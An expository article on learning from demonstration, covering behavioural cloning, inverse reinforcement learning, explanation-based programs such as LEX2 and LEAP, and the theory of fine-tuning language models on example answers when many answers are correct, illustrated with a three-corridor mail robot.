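# Learning from demonstrations when the examples differ from the intended goal

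## What a demonstration shows and what the learner has to assume

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or programming by demonstration, is a family of methods for teaching a machine a skill by showing it examples. Calinon (2019), in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, describes the aim as opening programming to novices, since people already teach one another this way. The methods suit tasks that are easier to do than to write down. A driver can steer along a winding road for an hour and still be unable to list rules that would let a program do the same. A recording of that hour shows what the driver did, but not what else would have been fine, what the driver was paying attention to, or whether the driver was any good. A program that learns from the recording has to fill those gaps with assumptions, and if they are false, it can reproduce the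 examples faithfully and still behave in ways nobody wanted.

The best-known early success is ALVINN, a driving system that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. While Pomerleau drove, a computer stored coarse camera images paired with his steering angles, and a neural network learned to predict the angle from the image. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the network had 30 by 32 inputs, one hidden layer of five units and 30 outputs, which was enough to drive across North America. Roboticists in the early 1990s mostly taught higher-level steps such as "pick" and "place", but by the end of the decade they had turned to the motions themselves, and the name "learning from demonstration" had spread through the work of Schaal and Atkeson. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, began from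 a network trained on human play. Training language models is now a major use. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, lists instruction-following, adaptation to specialist domains and safety training among the stages that rely on example answers.

### A robot with three corridors

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the mail room of an office building to the front desk. It can take corridor A, B or C, which are equally good because they have the same length, width and foot traffic. To teach the robot, a staff member steers it from the mail room to the front desk 100 times, 90 times through A, 10 times through B and never through C.

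Each trip is a *demonstration*, which is a recorded situation together with the action someone took in it. The member of staff is the *demonstrator*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the demonstrator can also be an existing control program, historical data or a mixture of several experts. The *intended goal* is what the people who train the robot want it to achieve, which here is to get parcels to the front desk soon and in one piece. They may never have written that down. If they do, the written version is the *specified objective*, and it can leave things out. For instance, "the parcel reaches the desk within five minutes" doesn't mention bumping into people. A *correct action* is any action that fully meets the intended goal in the situation at hand, and here the robot has three.

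A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation $x$, the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of each action $a$. Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, define the field as the development of policies from examples that pair states with actions. A *reward function* $r(x,a)$ scores each action by how well it serves the goal. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), a theoretical study, applies both concepts to question answering. An unknown reward function scores every question-answer pair between 0 and 1, and a demonstrator answers according to an unknown policy. In the robot example, the three corridors score (1, 1, 1) under the goal and appear in the demonstrator's record in the proportions (0.9, 0.1, 0).

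### Explaining, cloning and inferring a reward

Explanation-based learning relies on knowledge that the program already has. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out its general form. The program receives a single example, a definition of the concept to learn, and a "domain theory", a set of rules and facts about the subject. It uses the domain theory to prove that the example fits the definition, then keeps only the features used in the proof. In one of their illustrations, a red box stands safely on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. An end table weighs 5 by default, and a lighter object can safely stand on a heavier one. Colour plays no part in the proof, so the learned rule ignores it and covers any object on an end table if the object's volume times density is less than 5. A floor plan could serve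 as the robot's domain theory. The proof that A leads to the front desk would use the fact that A is open and connects the two rooms, and would leave out A's carpet. Such a proof shows that A works, but not that A is the best choice. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, pointed out that some systems of the time nevertheless recorded the proven action as the best one.

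Behavioural cloning needs no domain theory. It treats the demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem, with the situation as the input and the demonstrated action as the label. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the loss in essentially this form. It falls as the policy puts more probability on what the demonstrator did, and for the robot it is lowest when the probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so the robot learns (0.9, 0.1, 0). That is its *learned preference*, the ranking of actions that its choices express: A over B, and B over C.

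Supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a language model to reproduce example answers, is behavioural cloning. The prompt is the situation and the answer is the action, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same loss. A model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training therefore raises the probability of each next token that the expert wrote. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, after a few thousand examples the model reproduces their format and phrasing but has not learned why the expert's approach was a good one.

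Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the idea to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether, for a given controller, there is some cost function that makes it optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* illustrates the advantage with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloner that copies the expert's right turn at one junction has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never visited. A reward learner can learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, features that also exist in streets nobody demonstrated. The drawback is that, as Bagnell says, a single behaviour generally fits infinitely many reward functions. If the person in the mail room always picks one of the top-scoring corridors, the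 100 trips fit the scores (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) equally well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes some inverse methods for language models that extract both a reward and a policy from fine-tuning examples.

### What has to be true of the examples

The *representativeness assumption* is that the examples are a fair sample of the situations and actions that matter. Under this assumption, the recorded situations occur in roughly the proportions that the system will meet in use. How often an action appears also reflects how much people want it, so an action missing from the record is one they can do without. The part about actions is easy to overlook because people often build it into a method without stating it.

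*Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010) explicitly states the assumption that observed plans accurately represent a user's preferences. Its program observes the plans a user carries out and treats the more probable ones as preferred. In the paper's travel example, a model that gives the train 80% and the bus 20% represents a user who prefers the train. The paper later drops the assumption for users whose circumstances often rule out the plan they would like. Under the initial assumption, the corridor record shows a strong preference for A over B and no interest in C, but the goal supports neither conclusion.

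The *desirability assumption* is that the demonstrated actions are good ones, or the best available. Write $\tilde\pi$ for the demonstrator's policy and $r_\star$ for the true reward. In its strict form the assumption is

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; r_\star(x,a) = \max_{a'} r_\star(x,a').$$

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* calls this assumption demonstrator optimality. If rewards are only 0 or 1 and every question has a correct answer, the assumption means that all the demonstrated answers are correct. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* uses a looser version, in which the expert provides "optimal, or at least good" behaviour. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) discusses the assumption among the field's limitations, and *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) objects that the more complex the environment, the harder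 it is to find out whether the examples are optimal.

Under the formula, any demonstrated action is good, but an action that no one demonstrated may be good or bad. All 100 corridor trips are correct, so the record fully satisfies the desirability assumption. The cloner still gives C a probability of zero because the record is not representative. Checking the quality of each example is the obvious precaution, but it tests only for desirability and would miss this problem.

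A third assumption is that the learner can tell which features of an example were the reason for the action. Osa and colleagues list "What should we imitate?" among the basic questions for designers, since recordings contain redundant information and motions that the task doesn't need. An explanation-based program gets its answer from the domain theory. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers usually supply part of the answer when they choose the features that the reward may depend on. A cloner has to work from whatever correlations the data contain. Suppose that ten of the 100 trips took place on Fridays, when the demonstrator went through B to drop off a coffee with a colleague. The log records the day but not the coffee. A cloner that receives the day as an input will learn "B on Fridays, otherwise A". This rule will match all 100 trips, but the actual reason for going through B was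 the coffee, which had nothing to do with delivering parcels.

### Closing two of the corridors

While all three corridors are open, the cloned policy earns an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, which is the maximum. A test that counts delivered parcels would not distinguish it from a policy that chooses evenly among the three.

Now builders close A. If the engineers remove A from the robot's options and rescale the remaining probabilities, the robot uses B every time and the parcels still arrive. Then the builders close B as well. C still scores 1 under the goal, so it is the correct choice. But the cloned policy gives C a probability of 0, so rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. Without rescaling, the robot heads for a closed corridor on every trip, choosing A nine times out of ten.

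A real neural network would give C a tiny probability, and if C were the only option left, rescaling would raise that to 1. But a real robot can usually also wait, turn back or call for help. The choice between those and C would then depend on leftover probabilities for which the demonstrations gave no evidence. A reward learner that had settled on (1, 1, 0) would do little better, since C would score no higher than standing still. *Physical AI* makes the general point that a low imitation error does not guarantee success, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets when acting on its own.

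### How examples and goal come apart

The robot's difficulty so far is that several actions are correct and it sees only some of them. Such cases are common in mathematics and programming. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) observes that a mathematician's proof certifies one correct answer but gives no information about the others.

Different causes could have produced the same record of 90, 10 and 0, and another thousand trips under the same conditions would not show which one did. The demonstrator may be flawed. Perhaps A runs past a fire exit that carts must not block, and the member of staff never noticed. In that case, 90 of the 100 examples are wrong, and the robot should avoid the corridor it has learned to favour. Or the choice may have been constrained. Perhaps C is the best of the three, but builders had locked it for the month of the recording. Li and colleagues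 give the example of a poor graduate student who would rather travel by car but is nearly always seen walking.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. If every trip took place on a quiet morning, the record does not show that visitors fill A in the afternoon. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* describes a similar case, in which a program learns from a driver whose habits are fine for some traffic but wrong in an emergency, and drives the same way in both. Finally, the learner may infer the wrong reason for a choice. If the demonstrator used B on those ten Fridays because cleaners had left A's floor wet, but the log records only the day, the robot will avoid A on dry Fridays and use it on a Tuesday when the floor is wet.

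## Explained examples: from "this action works" to "prefer this action"

If the corridor log had recorded the state of the floor as well as the day, a robot that knew wet floors slow carts could have worked out that the demonstrator avoided A because of the water, not because it was Friday. Explanation-based learning uses this kind of knowledge to prove why a demonstrated action worked. Several programs of the 1980s also used these proofs to decide which action to prefer, although the proofs did not establish that one action was better than another.

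### How a proof becomes a rule

Flann and Dietterich illustrate the method with cups. Their domain theory is a short list of rules about household objects, and the program uses it to prove that an example satisfies the target concept, "cup". An object is a cup if it holds liquid, is stable, is liftable and is suitable for drinking. Other rules break these conditions down into physical features. An object holds liquid if its sides and bottom are made of non-porous materials, and it is stable if its bottom is flat. It is liftable if it is light and graspable. An object is graspable if it has a handle, or if it is small and has cylindrical sides made of insulating material.

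The first training example is a plastic cup without a handle. The program proves that it is a cup, and the proof forms a tree with "cup" at the top and observed features at the tips of the branches. Because the cup has no handle, the branch for "graspable" must use the rule about insulated cylinders. The program then rebuilds the same tree from the rules alone, leaving out the particulars of this cup, and collects the conditions at the tips. These are the *weakest preconditions* of the proof, the minimum conditions an object must meet for the same proof to work. The sides can be made of any light, non-porous, insulating material, such as styrofoam, so plastic is not required. The program stores these conditions as a new rule for recognising cups.

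Mitchell and colleagues also add an "operationality criterion", which limits the new rule to features that the program can check with little computation. Without it, the program would have nothing to learn, because the domain theory already contains a correct definition of a cup. With the new rule, the program no longer has to search for a proof each time it has to classify a plastic beaker.

A different example can yield a different rule. From a cup with plastic sides, a metal bottom and a handle, the program learns a rule that requires a handle and drops the insulation. If the theory is true, both rules are safe, because each gives a sufficient condition for being a cup. Writing $WP$ for the weakest preconditions and $TC$ for the target concept, the program has proved

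$$WP(x) \Rightarrow TC(x).$$

Now suppose that the example also belongs to some narrower concept $C$, such as "the kind of cup this household likes". A program can treat the same conditions as the definition of that concept:

$$C(x) \Leftrightarrow WP(x).$$

The proof doesn't support this second formula, but Flann and Dietterich found that many programs of the time relied on it. Michael Pazzani's program OCCAM had a theory of coercion, the use of threats to reach a goal. Given a story in which one country threatens to stop selling an essential product to another, OCCAM explained why the threat would work and used the preconditions as its definition of an economic sanction. The definition lacked an important condition, that the threatened country would pay more for the product elsewhere, until Pazzani added features to the program's descriptions of events.

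### A rule that fails on an easy integral

The same step matters more when the narrower concept is "the best thing to do". LEX2, a program for solving integrals, had a set of operators, each of which rewrites an expression. One of them, OP3, moves a constant outside the integral sign:

$$\text{OP3}:\quad \int r\,f(x)\,dx \;\longrightarrow\; r\int f(x)\,dx.$$

LEX2 learned when to use each operator from problems that it had solved by search. For example, OP3 turns $\int 5x^2\,dx$ into $5\int x^2\,dx$, which the power rule then solves. The target concept is "operator succeeds", which covers any operator that solves the problem or is the first step in a sequence that does. LEX2 proves that OP3 succeeded and extracts the weakest preconditions. The proof holds for any constant $c$ in place of 5 and any exponent $r$ in place of 2, except $r = -1$, for which the power rule does not work. LEX2 then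 stores the preference rule that if the problem has the form $\int c\,x^r\,dx$ with $r \neq -1$, the best operator is OP3.

The integral $\int 0x^4\,dx$ has this form, with $c = 0$ and $r = 4$. Following its rule, LEX2 moves the zero outside and goes on to integrate $x^4$, only to multiply the result by zero. It would do better to multiply out first, which leaves $\int 0\,dx$. Both routes reach the right answer, so it is true that OP3 succeeds on this problem. It is false that OP3 is the best operator. The proof established

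$$WP(s) \Rightarrow \text{succeeds}(\text{OP3}, s),$$

where $s$ is the problem, while the stored rule has "best" in place of "succeeds". Getting from one to the other would take an argument that no other operator does better, and LEX2 had none. Flann and Dietterich make the same criticism of PRODIGY, a problem solver that Steven Minton described in his doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 1988. It also learned preference rules from proofs of success.

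These rules were supposed to save time, but they can fail to do even that. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* gives $\int 0x^2\,dx$ as a case where following its rule makes LEX2 less efficient. It credits Richard Keller with the general point that a rule whose conditions are easy to check does not necessarily improve performance.

An obvious repair is to change what must be proved. Mitchell and colleagues had defined an operator as "useful" if the problem is still unsolved and the operator leads to a solvable one. They suggested changing the target concept so that the operator must lie on a minimum-cost solution path. The proof would then have to rule out lower-cost paths, including the one that multiplies out the zero, so it would block the faulty rule. The mail robot would have to prove from the floor plan that no open route is shorter than A. But the same proof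 would work for B and C, since the corridors are equally long, so the robot would have no grounds for favouring any of the three.

However, proofs of this kind can be infeasible. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the rules of chess contain everything needed to explain why a move is good or bad, but nobody would use them to explain why the opening move "pawn to king four" leads to a win or a draw, because the search would be too large. In other subjects, such as their examples of weather and share prices, the theory does not contain the answer at all. It is usually much easier to show that an action works than to compare it with every alternative, which helps explain why programs used the easier proof.

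### Three ways to find the narrower concept

Flann and Dietterich treated the missing step as a separate learning problem, which they called *theory-based concept specialization*. The learner has a domain theory that defines a broad concept and positive examples of a narrower concept within it, and must find the correct definition of the narrower one. For example, "operator succeeds" is a broad concept, and "best operator" is a narrower one within it. The theory supplies a vocabulary for describing the examples, but the learner has to infer from the examples which part of the broad concept the teacher has in mind.

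They compared three methods. Explanation-based generalisation, described above, takes a single example and uses the weakest preconditions of its proof as the definition. With the cup theory, it can produce only two definitions, one for each way an object can be graspable.

The multiple-example version proves that each example fits the target concept, then keeps the largest part that all the proofs share. If one cup is graspable because of its insulated sides and another because of its handle, the shared part includes "graspable" but not what makes an object graspable. This gives a third possible definition.

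*Induction over explanations*, Flann and Dietterich's own method, starts from the shared part of the proofs and looks for patterns in the details. Each variable in the shared proof is like a blank on a form, which every example fills in. If all the examples have the same entry in a blank, the method requires that entry, and if two blanks always match each other, it requires them to match. The handleless cup and the cup with the metal bottom both have plastic sides, so the program learns "cups with plastic sides". A third cup is all china. From this cup and the handleless one, which is all plastic, the program learns "cups made from a single material", because in each of them the sides and the bottom match. Flann and Dietterich call this a "no-coincidences" bias, since the method assumes that a regularity across all the examples is there for a reason. It can express 58 definitions with the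 same cup theory.

The corridor log shows how this method differs from behavioural cloning in its treatment of examples. Suppose the proof of a successful trip has a blank for the corridor, filled with A in 90 trips and B in 10. Because the entries differ, the method doesn't require a particular corridor. It accepts any open corridor that joins the two rooms, including C, which the cloner gave a probability of zero. If the recording had ended before the first trip through B, the method would have required A. One trip through B is therefore enough to change the result, however many trips go through A. This is convenient if the corridors are equally good, but if the demonstrator had a good reason to use A nine times out of ten, the method would discard the evidence for that preference.

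### The chess experiments

Flann and Dietterich tested the methods on five chess patterns, all taught in beginners' books or closely related to patterns that are. The broadest, "check with bad exchange", was the target concept throughout. In this pattern, a player is in check, and whatever legal move the player makes, the opponent can then win material. In a general king fork, the piece that gives check also makes the capture. A knight fork is a king fork by a knight, and a sliding fork is a king fork by a piece that can cross several squares, such as a rook. In a skewer, the captured piece stands behind the king.

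They ran each test with two domain theories. Flann wrote one, which represents the board as 64 squares joined along compass directions. Stuart Russell had independently written the other, which uses rows and columns as coordinates, as an exercise in logic programming. A method that worked with only one of them would depend on how someone phrased the rules of chess.

Flann and Dietterich ran the single-example method 20 times on each pattern, with a new random example each time. They gave the other two methods 50 random positive examples of each pattern. A definition counted as correct only if it classified every possible position as the teacher would. For the broadest pattern, the one that all three methods could learn, they also ran 1,000 trials to measure how many examples each method needed. The table's results for the single-example method come from an enhanced version that can generalise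 over how far a piece moves.

| Method | Patterns learned correctly, out of 5 | Examples needed to learn the broadest pattern in 99% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Single-example generalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple-example generalisation | 1 | 25 with Flann's theory, 37 with Russell's |
| Induction over explanations | 5 | 38 with either theory |

The two older methods failed on the narrower patterns because the rules of chess never require the checking piece and the capturing piece to be the same. No proof from those rules will contain that condition, however many examples the program explains. The multiple-example method learned that a knight must give the check in a knight fork, but only when it used Russell's theory, which happens to have a separate rule for knight moves. An engineer could add rules that mention the missing condition, but Flann and Dietterich reject this because the engineer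 would practically have to know the concept in advance.

Induction over explanations found the condition in the examples, since the same piece filled both the checking and capturing blanks in every fork. To succeed in 99% of trials, the method needed 8 random examples for the knight fork, 9 for the skewer and 14 for the sliding fork.

The number of examples depends on how quickly accidental regularities disappear. Suppose that $k$ features are irrelevant and independent, and that for each of them two random examples agree with probability $p$. With equally likely values, the chance that all $m$ examples agree on a given feature is $p^{m-1}$, so the chance that the method has correctly discarded every irrelevant feature is

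$$\left(1 - p^{\,m-1}\right)^k.$$

If there are ten such features with eight equally likely values each, five examples are enough for a 99% chance of success. With a hundred features, six are enough. Features with few values are harder to discard, so ten two-valued features require eleven examples.

The problem is worse when some features are much rarer than others. Only about one general king fork in ten involves a knight, and until the examples include one, the learned definition requires the forking piece to be a sliding piece. A random sample needs 22 examples to have a 90% chance of including at least one knight. The measured number of examples needed to learn the general king fork in 90% of trials was 21 or 22, depending on the theory. For most of that time, the learned definition would already have been correct for about nine forks in ten, so an ordinary accuracy test on positions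 drawn in the same proportions would have made it look nearly finished.

Flann and Dietterich compare the eight examples for a knight fork with the 3,327 that ID3, a standard program for learning decision trees, needed to reach 90% accuracy. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods because ID3 received the positions as binary strings, an encoding they describe as very poor. They also do not claim that recognising these patterns would make a program play better chess.

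The study gave the new method ideal conditions, since every example was a true instance of the pattern and the examples were drawn at random from all the possible ones. The method keeps a requirement only if all the examples satisfy it, so one mislabelled position, in which a rook gives check and a bishop makes the capture, would remove the central condition from the definition of a fork, that the same piece does both. If colour is one of the blanks, a teacher who shows only forks by Black will produce a program that does not recognise forks by White. The method therefore still depends on the desirability and representativeness assumptions. The domain theory reduces what has to be learned from the examples, but only the examples distinguish the preferred actions from the merely successful ones.

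### Legal circuits and good circuits

LEAP, an apprentice program for computer-chip design that Sridhar Mahadevan described in 1985, learned rules about which design steps were correct and then used them as preferences. According to Dietterich, LEAP received example steps and used its theory of circuits to prove that each was legal, meaning that the resulting circuit was correct. It then generalised each proof into a rule in the usual way. When it later designed something itself, it gave these rules priority over other steps that were just as provably correct but that it had not observed.

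Suppose that a specification calls for an output that is on exactly when both inputs are off. A single NOR gate does this, and so does an AND gate with an inverter on each input. A theory of logic is enough to prove that both circuits satisfy the specification. An engineer might choose the second because the inverted signals already exist elsewhere on the chip and can be reused. A program that learned as LEAP did would prove the second circuit correct and favour it from then on, even on chips where both inverters would have to be added. The specified objective and the proof cover only the output, while the intended goal also includes cost, speed and space.

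According to Dietterich, the proof technique is sound, but ranking observed steps above other legal steps relies on an assumption that goes beyond the theory. If the engineer's steps are good, LEAP learns something valuable, because a designer wants good circuits and LEAP's theory could identify only legal ones. The same problem can arise when developers give a language model reasons along with example answers, since a reason why an answer is acceptable need not be a reason to choose it over others.

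This suggests keeping two sets of rules, one for which steps are legal and one for which legal step to choose. Proofs can justify the first set. The second needs evidence about what engineers want, and perhaps a weaker kind of theory. One candidate is a *determination*, a statement that certain features determine the answer to a question, without specifying how. In Dietterich's example, which follows a proposal by Russell, an object's colour, size and shape together determine whether it is pretty. A learner that knows this, but not which objects are pretty, can see one pretty small red square and infer that all small red squares are pretty.

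A chip designer could similarly specify that the choice between these two circuits depends only on whether the inverted signals are already available. One example of the designer's choice when the signals are available would then be enough for the program to infer which circuit to prefer in all such cases, but it would not apply that preference to chips without them.

*Using Determinations in EBL* (Mahadevan, 1989) proposed determinations as a solution to the problem of incomplete theories, which are too weak to prove that an example belongs to the target concept. A theory of correct circuits, for example, is incomplete if the target is "good circuit". *On the Tractability of Learning from Incomplete Theories* (Mahadevan and Tadepalli) found limits to this solution. It analysed five kinds of determination and the family of functions that fits each. Only two of the five families were learnable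 in polynomial time, that is, without the effort growing explosively with the size of the problem. *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan, Mitchell and colleagues, 1993) later presented apprenticeship as a general way of acquiring knowledge.

### When a program only gets faster

LEX2 and LEAP both turned proofs of success into preferences, but LEX2 took a longer route to the right integral, whereas LEAP produced a different circuit. Dietterich's *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986) offers a way to tell such cases apart. It builds on Allen Newell's 1981 proposal to describe a program by its goals and knowledge while ignoring how it works inside. At this "knowledge level", one predicts that the program will choose an action that it knows will lead to one of its goals.

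Such a prediction can leave several actions open. Dietterich's later chapter illustrates this with Garfield, the cartoon cat, who is hungry and comes across several refrigerators. An observer who knows his goal and what he knows about refrigerators can predict that he will open at least one, but not which he will open first. Similarly, before LEAP has seen any examples, it has many ways to meet its goal of producing legal circuits.

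Dietterich tests whether a program has acquired knowledge by imagining it with unlimited time and memory, before and after learning. If its behaviour is the same both times, it has only become faster, which Dietterich calls *symbol-level learning*. If the examples have changed its behaviour, it has learned at the knowledge level. The cup recogniser has only become faster, because it could already have proved that the beaker was a cup.

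By this test, LEX2 has also only become faster, since with enough time it could solve every solvable integral before it had learned any rules. Flann and Dietterich accept this, and note that the bad advice about $\int 0x^4\,dx$ never gives the user a wrong answer. But the part of the program that recommends operators, taken alone, did more than become faster. It made no recommendations before learning, and afterwards it recommended OP3 for an integral where another operator was better. LEX2 therefore contains a preference that the theory does not support, but the rest of the program prevents it from affecting the answer. LEAP has no such protection, so although it could produce every legal design before learning, afterwards it produced only the kinds it had learned to favour.

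The effect of the mail robot's rule would depend on how the robot uses it. If "try A first" only sets the order in which the robot examines routes, and it then compares all of them, the rule affects only computing time. If the robot sets off down the first corridor it can prove will work, the rule determines which corridor it takes.

However, this test assumes unlimited time. Dietterich applies it to a chess grandmaster. Anyone who knows the rules of chess could in principle work out perfect play, so by this test the grandmaster's years of study have added only speed. Dietterich calls this conclusion very unsatisfying, and deals with it by treating the grandmaster's store of familiar positions as a separate system whose knowledge does grow. The assumption also fails for any program with a deadline. If LEX2 had to stop after a fixed number of steps, a poor preference rule could keep it from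 finding the solution, and the examples it had learned from would then affect its answers as well as its speed.

Soar, a general problem-solving program by John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell, shows that a program can also acquire knowledge without acquiring an unsupported preference. It learned by "chunking", which meant storing a generalised form of each result it worked out, much as explanation-based programs do. On its own, chunking only saves repeated work. Dietterich reports that the three showed in 1987 that if Soar takes in outside information and processes it in a particular way, chunking can store that information in long-term memory for use in later problems. This gives Soar new knowledge, but only what it was given and what follows from it. To favour one of several legal actions based on a few examples, it would need a further assumption about what the examples mean. Dietterich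 leaves finding a simple mechanism that could supply one as an open challenge.

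## Demonstrations when several answers are correct

LEAP preferred the design steps it had observed, but it had a theory it could use to prove that other steps were legal. A language model fine-tuned on example answers usually has no such theory. A maths question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, but the training set may contain only one. The loss depends only on that solution, so it does not distinguish other correct answers from wrong ones.

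### Matching the demonstrator's frequencies

For a single question, let $q(a)$ be the share of demonstrations that give the answer $a$. The cloning loss, also called the log-loss, is then

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a).$$

To see why the observed frequencies minimise it, compare $\pi$ with the policy that copies $q$ exactly. Since $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$,

$$L(\pi)-L(q) = -\sum_{q(a)>0} q(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_{q(a)>0} \bigl(q(a)-\pi(a)\bigr) = 1-\sum_{q(a)>0}\pi(a) \;\ge\; 0.$$

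The policy that exactly copies the demonstrations is the only one that minimizes the training loss. This result doesn't depend on the reward function, so an answer that nobody demonstrated gets zero probability, whether it is correct or wrong.

The same thing happens gradually during training. A model typically computes a score $z_a$ for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. If the scores can move independently, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a demonstration of answer $a^*$ changes them by

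$$\Delta z_b = \eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[b=a^*]-\pi(b)\bigr).$$

Suppose that three correct answers have a probability of 0.3 each and one wrong answer has 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, a demonstration of the first answer raises its score by 0.7 and lowers the others by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.08. The other two correct answers lose about a third of their probability, while the wrong answer loses only a fifth, because the step lowers the scores of likelier answers more. In a real network the answers share parameters, so raising the score of one answer can also raise the scores of similar answers.

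Training on correct answers can also benefit wrong answers that resemble them. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions, each paired with its correct answer. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 60% to 66%, but the most plausible wrong answers became barely less likely. They then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers to the same questions and scored each option by the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which raised accuracy to 81%. The method can't easily generate answers, so the result applies to choosing among given options, but it suggests that the correct demonstrations left out information the model could readily use.

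Frequency matching does no harm on a question the demonstrator has answered correctly many times, because every answer the learner copies is correct. It can do harm on new questions, where the learner has to rely on what it inferred from the old ones.

### Two ways for likelihood to fail

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* turns this into a precise problem. The *value* of a policy is the average reward of its answers,

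$$V_r(\pi)=\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(x)$ now stands for the probability that question $x$ comes up. If rewards are 0 or 1, the value is simply the share of answers that are correct. The set of correct answers to a question is $\sigma_r(x)=\{y: r(x,y)=1\}$, and it may be enormous. The learner sees $m$ questions, each with one answer from the demonstrator, and must come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's value. It gets no credit for reproducing the demonstrator's style or for finding every correct answer.

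No learner can do this without some assumption about its target. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, small class $\Pi$. The paper proposes assuming instead that the true reward function belongs to a known, small class $\mathcal{R}$. For maths homework, this means modelling what makes a solution correct rather than how particular students write their solutions.

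If the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small class of reward functions is weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Any small class of policies yields an equally small class of reward functions, because each policy can be turned into the rule "an answer is correct if this policy might give it". The reverse conversion fails because even a single reward function is compatible with a huge number of perfect demonstrators. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, a demonstrator could choose evenly among any non-empty subset of the correct answers to each question. That gives $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, different policies, all with a value of 1.

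In the paper's first failure theorem, the learner can consider all such policies. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis about the reward, only 0 is ever correct, while under the other, both answers always are. The first hypothesis is true, so the demonstrator always answers 0. Maximum likelihood then requires the learner to answer 0 to every question in the training set, but doesn't constrain its other answers. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others fits the data perfectly, and the second hypothesis allows it. With 100 examples drawn from 10,000 equally likely questions, this policy is right at most 1% of the time.

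The theorem shows only that some policy with the highest likelihood fails. Answering 0 everywhere has the same likelihood, and a neural network trained on a hundred zeros would probably do that. If it did, the reason would be the network's tendency to extend simple patterns, since maximizing likelihood doesn't favor either policy.

The second failure theorem shows that shrinking the class as a remedy can be worse. In the smaller class, each hypothesis contributes just one policy, which chooses evenly among the answers that hypothesis counts as correct. Suppose one question has 20 possible answers. The true set of correct answers has 11 members, and a rival hypothesis has a set of 10. The two sets share only $y^*$, the answer the demonstrator always gives.

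Under the rival hypothesis, the even policy gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/10. Under the true one it gives 1/11, because it has one more answer to cover. After $m$ demonstrations the likelihoods are

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^m \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^m,$$

so the learner adopts the rival. It then chooses evenly among ten answers, of which only $y^*$ is correct, and is right a tenth of the time. More data makes matters worse in one respect, since after 100 demonstrations the rival's likelihood is about 13,800 times as high. The paper's proof builds the same case for any $\varepsilon$, with $s=\lceil 1/\varepsilon\rceil$ answers in the rival set, $s+1$ in the true set and $2s$ in all. The learner's value is $1/s$, which is at most $\varepsilon$, and setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives the numbers above.

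This failure depends on the demonstrator's habit of repeating $y^*$. A demonstrator who chose uniformly at random among the 11 correct answers would soon give one that the rival excludes, and the rival's likelihood would drop to zero. The chance of seeing only $y^*$ in $m$ demonstrations would be $(1/11)^m$. The learner goes wrong because it treats this repetition as evidence that few answers are correct, when the repetition only reflects the demonstrator's preference.

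### Hedging between definitions of "correct"

In the 20-answer case there was a safe choice all along. Both hypotheses count $y^*$ as correct, so a learner that answered $y^*$ would be right whichever was true. The paper's alternative algorithm generalises this idea. It keeps a weight for every hypothesis in $\mathcal{R}$, starting at 1, and handles each question as follows:

1. It gives the answer with the most weight behind it, where the weight behind an answer is the total weight of the hypotheses that count it as correct.
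2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, but not whether its own answer was right.
3. It discards every hypothesis that counts the demonstrated answer as wrong. It keeps the weight of those that count both answers as correct, and doubles the weight of those that count the demonstrated answer as correct but its own as wrong.

The doubling guards against mistakes that the learner has no evidence of. If one of those hypotheses is true, the learner has just made a mistake, and the doubling gives that hypothesis more influence next time.

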